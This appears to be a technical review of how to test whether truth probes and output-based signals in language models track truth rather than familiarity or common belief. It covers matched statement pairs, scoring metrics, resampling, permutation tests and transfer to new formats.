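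Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training text, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented things that no text could have mentioned. They used a program to generate 500 new city names from letter sequences in real ones. They then removed names that appeared in a geographical database, leaving 310, and names that a web search matched to a real city with nearly the same spelling, leaving 219. They paired these with invented countries, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two other datasets cover medicines and the diseases they treat, and the meanings of nouns.

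Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of their probes learned only from true and false statements, including Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe and one from Bürger and colleagues. To let these probes abstain, they used conformal prediction, which calibrates a probe's scores on separate data and returns every plausible label. If it returned both labels or none, they counted the statement as "neither". Two other probes learned from true, false and "neither" statements. One of these, their own sAwMIL, uses the activations at every token instead of only the last.

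The true-or-false probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probes did substantially better, and sAwMIL transferred best to topics outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent rather than opposite, scoring 1.93 on a scale where 1 means they lie along a single line and 2 means they are fully independent.

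Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted the models' activations along each probe's truth direction and compared the effects on the correct ending and a random one. The standardised difference was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' probe and 0.155 for the mass-mean probe.

Part of the three-way probes' advantage comes from the design, because only they were trained on invented names. Every invented name belongs to a "neither" statement, so a probe could classify these statements correctly by detecting unfamiliar names, without any information about whether the model can judge the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented entities need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge. Real facts that fail the completion check would be a harder test, since their names would look like any others.

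In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of unfamiliar names from the effect of lacking a truth value, so they added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, doesn't exist either, but it probably appears often in training text. They used the same 16 models and three topics as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad.

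Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained it with the invented statements labelled true and counted how many of its classifications changed. They did the same with the fictional statements. The activations stayed the same, so the test measures how much the probe depends on the labels.

| Topic | True statements | Invented statements | Fictional statements |
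|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 1,752 | 700 |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 1,000 | 804 |
| Word definitions | 2,469 | 3,500 | 2,448 |

Relabelling the invented statements flipped up to 40% of verdicts, with the highest rates for word definitions, while relabelling the fictional ones flipped at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of verdicts depends more on familiarity than on linguistic form.

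The difference in group sizes complicates this conclusion. In word definitions, invented statements outnumber true ones, so after relabelling they make up most of the "true" class and the probe has to change a lot to fit them. The fictional group is smaller in every topic. A comparison with equal numbers would show how much of the difference is due to familiarity. Without one, the 40% is mainly a reason for test writers to decide in advance how to label such statements and to score them separately.

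### Truth and common belief

A pair may have correct labels and concern a fact the model has learned, and still fail to separate truth from what people believe.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bats can fly | yes | yes |
| Bats are deaf | no | no |
| Bats can see | yes | less so |
| Bats are blind | no | yes |

A signal that follows belief rather than truth ranks "Bats can fly" above "Bats are deaf", which is correct, but it also ranks "Bats are blind" above "Bats can see", which is wrong.

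Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA around common misconceptions. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely to appear in the kind of text the model was trained on, which happens when people often repeat the error. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643) is a different kind of error, because no common belief supports it.

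Better learning should reduce arithmetic errors but may increase imitative falsehoods. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful on these questions than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues note that awkward phrasing in the questions could also cause errors, so some false answers may not be imitative falsehoods.

TruthfulQA counts a statement as true only if it is literally true about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is labeled false even though it is true according to astrology. When an outside researcher had to pick the true answer from two, they disagreed with the labels on 7 of 100 questions. If all seven labels were wrong, a perfect truth signal would match the labels on only 93% of those questions. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. Many of TruthfulQA's labels can also be guessed from the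 wording, so the test doesn't cleanly separate truth from belief.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* instead compares false statements that differ in whether people once believed them. For each of 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that people of the time would probably have accepted and 120 on related topics that they would probably have rejected. An example of the first kind is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a standard view in Victorian physics.

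A truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's data gave falsehoods that people believed at the time an average score of −1.10 and falsehoods they rejected −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true statements they already accepted. Past belief therefore didn't raise the score. A second probe, trained to separate the two groups of falsehoods, was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003).

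This is good evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply detect whether people ever believed a claim. It is weaker evidence about belief today, because modern texts mostly describe the aether as a discarded theory, so present-day belief matches truth in both groups. The groups may also differ in style or content. The instructions for the era-believed statements asked for superseded theories and mistaken medical ideas, while the instructions for the rejected statements also asked for invented historical events. If the second probe learned that difference, we can't conclude much about belief from its right angle with the truth probe.

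The truth probe's scores can also shift with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a historical character lowered the average score by 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed and by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected.

Marks and Tegmark restricted their main sets to simple, uncontroversial statements because they wanted facts that their models had very likely learned. For such facts, truth coincides with common belief and with the content of reference books and most other texts. A signal that follows any of these would score the same as one that follows truth, and adding more statements about cities would not change that. Separating truth from common belief requires misconceptions, each paired with a true statement in the same style, such as "Bats are blind"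 and "Bats can see". Experts supply the labels for these pairs, so the pairs can't separate truth from what experts currently believe.

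## Scoring the pairs and testing whether the result transfers

After checking the pairs, a researcher runs every statement through the model and records one number for each, either a probe's output or the probability the model assigns to the statement. These numbers can be summarised in at least four ways, and on the same data one way can give a perfect score while another gives a score no better than guessing.

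### Four scores from the same eight numbers

The table shows invented scores for four pairs. Statements that score above 0.5 count as true.

| Pair | True statement | False statement | Does the true one score higher? | Are both labels right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes | no |

The true statement scores higher in every pair, so the pairwise score is 100%. The AUROC compares each true statement with all four false ones, not only its partner. The true statement at 0.9 scores higher than all four, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the other two each score higher than two, so the AUROC is 11/16, or 0.6875. Accuracy is 62.5%, because the cut-off mislabels the false statement at 0.7 and the true ones at 0.4 and 0.3. Only the second pair has both statements labelled correctly, so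 the last score is 25%.

| Score | Result | Chance | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher | 100% | 50% | Given two matched statements, the signal can pick out the true one |
| AUROC over all statements | 0.6875 | 0.5 | The signal ranks statements about different facts on one scale |
| Accuracy at a fixed cut-off | 62.5% | 50% | With this cut-off, the signal can label single statements |
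| Share of pairs with both labels right | 25% | 25% | The cut-off falls between the true and the false version of the same fact |

The scores disagree because this signal varies more between facts than within pairs. The signal is 0.15 to 0.2 higher for each true statement than for its partner, but the pair averages range from 0.2 to 0.8. Such variation might come from how famous a city is. Comparing the two statements in a pair removes it, but a lie detector has to classify a statement without its partner.

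AUROC makes little use of the pairing, because only n of the n² comparisons in a set of n pairs are within a pair. In the example, the signal orders all four comparisons within pairs correctly but only 7 of the other 12. With 250 pairs, only 250 of the 62,500 comparisons, or 0.4%, are within pairs. A signal could therefore order every pair correctly with little effect on its AUROC, so researchers who match pairs should report both AUROC and the share of pairs ordered correctly.

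A detector that labels every statement false has 50% accuracy on balanced pairs, the same as a coin toss. The two differ in the share of pairs with both labels right, which is 0% for the detector and 25% for the coin toss.

The last two scores also depend on the cut-off. Lowering it to 0.25 in the example would raise accuracy to 75% and the share of fully correct pairs to 50%. But anyone who picks the cut-off after seeing the test scores will overestimate how well the detector works on new statements, so the cut-off has to come from the training pairs or a separate set.

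### Rejection bias

A signal can separate true from false statements fairly well and still classify far too many as false. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (2026), measured a strong bias of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They took 235 claims from 11 syntax articles in the journal *Glossa* and paired each with a false counterpart. One true claim is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject. The false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative", another grammatical case. Language models instructed to avoid words such as "not" drafted the false claims, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

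When GPT-5.2 judged the claims one at a time, it rejected 92.3% of the false claims but accepted only 52.0% of the true ones. Its overall accuracy was 72.1%, the average of these two rates, because half the claims were true and half were false. That figure hides the model's bias towards rejecting claims, and it would change with a different mix. With the same error rates, accuracy would be about 84% if four-fifths of the claims were false, and about 60% if four-fifths were true. The two rates also imply that the model labelled both claims correctly in at least 44% and at most 52% of pairs.

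The bias depends on how the claims are presented. In lists of ten, GPT-5.2 accepted 68.5% of the true claims and rejected 80.9% of the false ones, an accuracy of 74.7%. It made fewer mistakes on true claims and more on false ones, similar to the effect of lowering its cut-off for accepting a claim.

In a third format, the model saw both claims in a pair and had to choose the more accurate one. It chose the true claim 80.9% of the time when that claim came first and 78.3% when it came second. Catalán Gris and Gerdes warn that this is an easier task, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 72.1%. Choosing between two claims requires no cut-off, so a tendency to reject both doesn't affect the score. But the order of the claims can affect the choice. When the model had to choose between two unrelated true claims, it picked the second about 61% of the time. Researchers who use this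 format should therefore show every pair in both orders.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes think the asymmetry reflects caution more than a lack of knowledge. A rough calculation suggests that caution accounts for the asymmetry but not for the number of errors. If the model's confidence in true claims and in false ones follows two bell curves of equal width, the acceptance rates of 52.0% and 7.7% put the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Even the best cut-off would then raise accuracy only to about 77%. For the lists of ten, the same calculation gives a distance of about 1.4, so the lists changed the cut-off without improving the separation.

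Some of the rejected claims may also be debatable. The study labels claims as true because a journal published them, and linguists with different theories could disagree about a claim that covers all the verbs in a language. The study covers only one model and one journal.

### How much luck can explain

The two statements in a pair share a subject and a template, so 250 pairs are not 500 independent observations. Treating them as independent can make the margin of error too wide or too narrow. It can be too wide if an obscure name lowers both scores in a pair, because the false statement then tends to get the right label and the true one the wrong label, and accuracy varies less across samples than it would with 500 separate statements. The margin can be too narrow if the model has learned only some of the facts, because it tends to label both statements correctly for those facts, and accuracy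 varies more across samples.

Resampling whole pairs handles both cases. The researcher draws 250 pairs at random from the 250, putting each back after drawing it, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The two statements in a pair stay together. The researcher computes the score on a few thousand of these samples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. If the false statements were made by exchanging countries among a group of cities, the researcher draws whole groups instead of single pairs.

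Comparisons between two signals should use the same resampled pairs for both. Suppose a probe gets 200 of 250 pairs right and sentence probability gets 195. The probe alone is right on 15 pairs, and sentence probability alone is right on 10. The probe leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of about 4 points either way, so the lead could easily be luck. Treating the two results as separate samples would give a margin of about 7 points.

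Luck can also affect the score through the choice of layer. The best layer differs between models. In the 14 small models that Vicidomini tested, it ranged from block 10 of 28 to block 20 of 32. Researchers therefore usually try every layer and report the best score, but the highest of 29 scores will tend to look good even if no layer contains any information about truth.

Vicidomini measured this effect by repeating the search with meaningless labels:

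1. Run the full analysis, including the search over layers, and record the best AUROC on held-out pairs.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "true" and "false".
3. Run the full analysis again with these labels, including the search, and record the best AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the result is at least as high as the one from step 1.

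Swapping within pairs keeps one statement of each pair labelled true and the other false, so the subjects stay balanced. With B repetitions, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: A_b\ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where A_obs is the AUROC with the real labels and A_b is the AUROC from repetition b.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on 45 pairs of familiar facts, the best AUROC across layers was 0.938. Over 200 repetitions with swapped labels, the best AUROC averaged 0.588, and 95% of the results were below 0.664. None reached 0.938, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005. The 0.588 is a fairer baseline than 0.5 because it includes the increase in AUROC that comes from picking the best layer by chance.

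With 200 repetitions, p cannot fall below 1/201 however strong the signal is. Vicidomini's two sets of 250 pairs, with AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.638, have the same p-value as the familiar facts. This p-value is evidence that the signals aren't luck, but it doesn't measure their strength. The repetitions also have to use the same set as the result they check, because chance scores vary more in smaller sets. An AUROC of 0.638 would be unremarkable among the swapped results for 45 pairs, but not among those for 250.

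The swaps correct the p-value but not the AUROC, so the best of 29 held-out scores is still a slightly optimistic estimate. Choosing the layer on one group of pairs and scoring it on another removes this bias. The repeated search should also include any other choice made by looking at the scores, such as the token position or the type of probe.

### Text probability beside every probe result

Like other tests that shuffle labels, the swap test can't reveal whether a probe's signal follows likelihood instead of truth. To see whether the probe adds anything, researchers have to compare it with the probability the model assigns to the text. The model computes this probability as it processes the statement, so the comparison takes almost no extra computation. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 is interesting if text probability gets 0.55 on the same statements, but much less so if text probability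 also gets 0.80.

The scoring method affects how strong text probability is as a baseline. A rare name lowers the probability of both statements in a pair. This doesn't hurt the comparison within the pair, but it worsens AUROC, which measures the ranking across all statements. A probe may therefore beat text probability on AUROC only because it is less sensitive to rare names.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reduce this problem by comparing a statement with itself. They place it after the heading "The following statement is factually true:" and then after the same heading with "false". For a statement y of L tokens, they compute

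$$E(y)=\frac{\log P(y\mid \text{"true" heading})-\log P(y\mid \text{"false" heading})}{L}$$

and average the result over five wordings of the headings. If a statement of ten tokens has a log probability of −20 after the first heading and −22 after the second, E is 0.2. A rare name might lower these to −40 and −42, but E would still be 0.2.

Srey and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The statements come from a translated edition of the True-False dataset that covers eight languages. The table gives the average AUROCs for English.

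| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the statement | 0.725 |
| Perplexity | 0.724 |
| P(True) | 0.618 |
| P(True), as a share of the combined probability of "true" and "false" | 0.744 |
| Contrast between the two headings | 0.778 |

The contrast raises the AUROC by about 0.05 over plain likelihood without training, but it is better at ranking statements than at labelling them. An earlier method based on the same idea, which labels a statement true if the "true" heading makes it more probable, was right on only 65% of the English statements.

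These averages depend too much on the model and the prompt format to serve as a standard for other probes. On held-out English statements, the contrast reached 0.879 for Qwen-3.5-4B, a base model with four billion parameters. In base models with plain text, the adjusted P(True) averaged 0.782 over the eight languages, ahead of the contrast at 0.736. In instruction-trained models with a chat format, the contrast was ahead, at 0.652 compared with 0.550. A researcher therefore needs to run several output-based signals on the model under test and compare the probe with the strongest one.

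Srey and colleagues did not compare any of these signals with a probe, and their statements are not matched pairs. The original True-False dataset contains absurd falsehoods, so plain likelihood could score much lower than 0.725 on a matched set.

If a probe does no better than the plain likelihood baseline, it may be tracking familiar wording. The contrast baseline already draws on the model's information about truth, because the headings mention truth. A probe that only equals the contrast may well track truth, but it adds nothing to what the model's outputs already provide.

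### New sentence forms and questions

A good score on held-out pairs from the same templates doesn't show whether the signal works on other material. The researcher therefore tests transfer last, applying the same probe to a different kind of material without retraining it. Output-based signals need this test too. When Srey and colleagues gave their models the same statements in translation, the contrast's AUROC was 0.731 in Spanish but only 0.581 in Hindi.

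Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four types of probe on simple statements about six topics, such as animal classes and the locations of cities. Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 8B. As a preliminary check, they replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Probes trained on this version scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the real model. So the probes were using something the model had learned, but this could have been which wordings are familiar rather than which statements are true.

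The first test used pairs of simple statements joined with "and" or "or". All four types of probe scored above 0.5 on both kinds of combination, and they did better with "and" on three of the topics. The facts in these sentences had already appeared in the training statements, so the result shows transfer to a new structure but not to new facts. Probes trained only on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on some topics, depending on the model, from none of the six for Llama 2 7B to all six for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B.

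Bao and colleagues next tested the probes on questions. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam collection and paired each correct answer with one wrong option. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model. The probes again did better than chance. Putting worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and it made little difference whether three of the five examples had wrong answers. The probes therefore seemed to respond more to the final answer than to the correctness of the text before it.

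Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. This is a low bar, since a score of 0.52 would pass, and on a small set that could be chance. Their test of a probe as a filter is more informative. Of the model's TriviaQA answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe labelled 80.26% of all the answers true, and 64.06% of those were correct.

The published percentages also show what kinds of errors the filter made:

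| | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93% | 7% |
| Wrong answers | 65% | 35% |

The filter kept nearly all the correct answers but caught only about a third of the wrong ones. This is the opposite of GPT-5.2's rejection bias. A likely reason is that the cut-off came from simple statements and doesn't suit answers to questions. If so, a few hundred labelled answers would be enough to set a better cut-off, but how well the probe ranks the answers would limit the improvement.

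### New instructions and harder tasks

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a group at Boston University changed one condition at a time. They mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and built tasks of increasing difficulty from city locations and arithmetic.

| Task | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 1,594 |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 2,000 |
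| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 2,000 |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1,000 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 1,000 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 1,000 |

Other tasks used negated facts, two facts joined by "and", and counts for two countries at once. False sums were off by no more than 10 so that they looked reasonable.

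A probe trained on the two-city counting task was almost perfect on that task but scored only 0.57 with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether the count was right, but the first probe was using the wrong direction to read it.

The model can solve the two-city task without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the named country. When the researchers lengthened the list, most of the drop came with the third city, where this shortcut stops working. The facts were as easy as before, so a lack of geographical knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop. But longer lists also make the statements longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

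At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simplest city tasks, which share almost no words with sums. But a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. This failure is harder to interpret than the one with five cities because the researchers didn't check whether the model could solve the sums. If it hadn't computed the answer by the end of the statement, there may have been little for any probe to detect.

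The group also tested whether an instruction changes the truth direction. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. Probes trained without the instruction lost much of their accuracy at some layers when it was added.

Their control experiments suggest that most of the change in the directions comes from reading the activations at a point where the model is about to answer, and that the question itself matters little. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", so that the statement's full stop came last, the directions stayed close to the originals. Replacing the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright." while keeping "Answer:" still changed the directions, though less. A researcher who moves a probe from plain statements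 to a chat should keep reading the activations at the statement's full stop if possible, or else retrain the probe.

The instruction also helped on the simplest city tasks, where probes trained on one or two operations scored between 0.96 and 1.0 with it. Without it, the two-operation probe had transferred poorly. In three other models, with two to nine billion parameters, probes again transferred poorly to the harder counting tasks. The benefit of instructions varied, and in the Gemma models it appeared mainly for probes trained on counting.

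*Testing the Limits* suggests that difficulty may explain why the truth probes of Bao and colleagues transfer less well to exam and trivia questions than to combined statements. But those questions also differ from simple statements in subject, format and clarity, and neither study varies all of these separately. The choice of layer could also contribute. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, where *Testing the Limits* finds that the general truth direction is about as strong as the one that reverses when a statement is negated with "not". By layer 16, the general direction was stronger, so a probe there might have transferred better.

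### Are template pairs too artificial?

A probe's score on template pairs may have little bearing on whether it can catch falsehoods in actual use, because people rarely ask a chatbot whether Lyon is in Switzerland and a model's real mistakes seldom fit a template. The five-city result supports this concern, since a probe that was nearly perfect on one template almost failed on another about the same facts. Probes also did much worse on answers that models had written freely. Srey and colleagues concede that short statements of single facts suit controlled comparison but miss more complex kinds of factuality.

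Defenders of template pairs can reply that controlled and realistic tests measure different things. A controlled test shows whether a signal still tracks truth when wording and plausibility are held constant, while a realistic test shows whether a detector works on the kind of text it will be used on. A detector can pass the realistic test by relying on something other than truth, such as false answers being longer, and then fail when another model writes shorter ones. Matched pairs can reveal this, but they can't show how often the detector will be right about a paragraph of medical advice.

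Bao and colleagues also trained probes directly on MMLU questions and tested them on other MMLU questions. These probes generally had a lower AUROC than the probes trained on simple statements. One possible reason is that the labels on simple statements match what the model has learned, while many exam questions are too hard for it. This result favours training probes on templated statements, but the probes still need to be tested on realistic text.

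The objection is partly right, because a large jump from templates to free text is hard to interpret. If a probe scores 0.95 on city pairs and 0.60 on a chatbot's answers, the drop could come from the wording, the format, the difficulty of the facts or the cut-off. Smaller steps can separate these causes. A researcher could start with "The city of Lyon is in France" and its false partner, then reword both as "You will find Lyon in France", then present "France" and "Switzerland" as answers to a question about Lyon. The facts and labels stay the same, so a drop at any step must come from the change in form. The researcher would move on to the model's own answers only after these steps, since the model produces both the facts and the errors in those answers.
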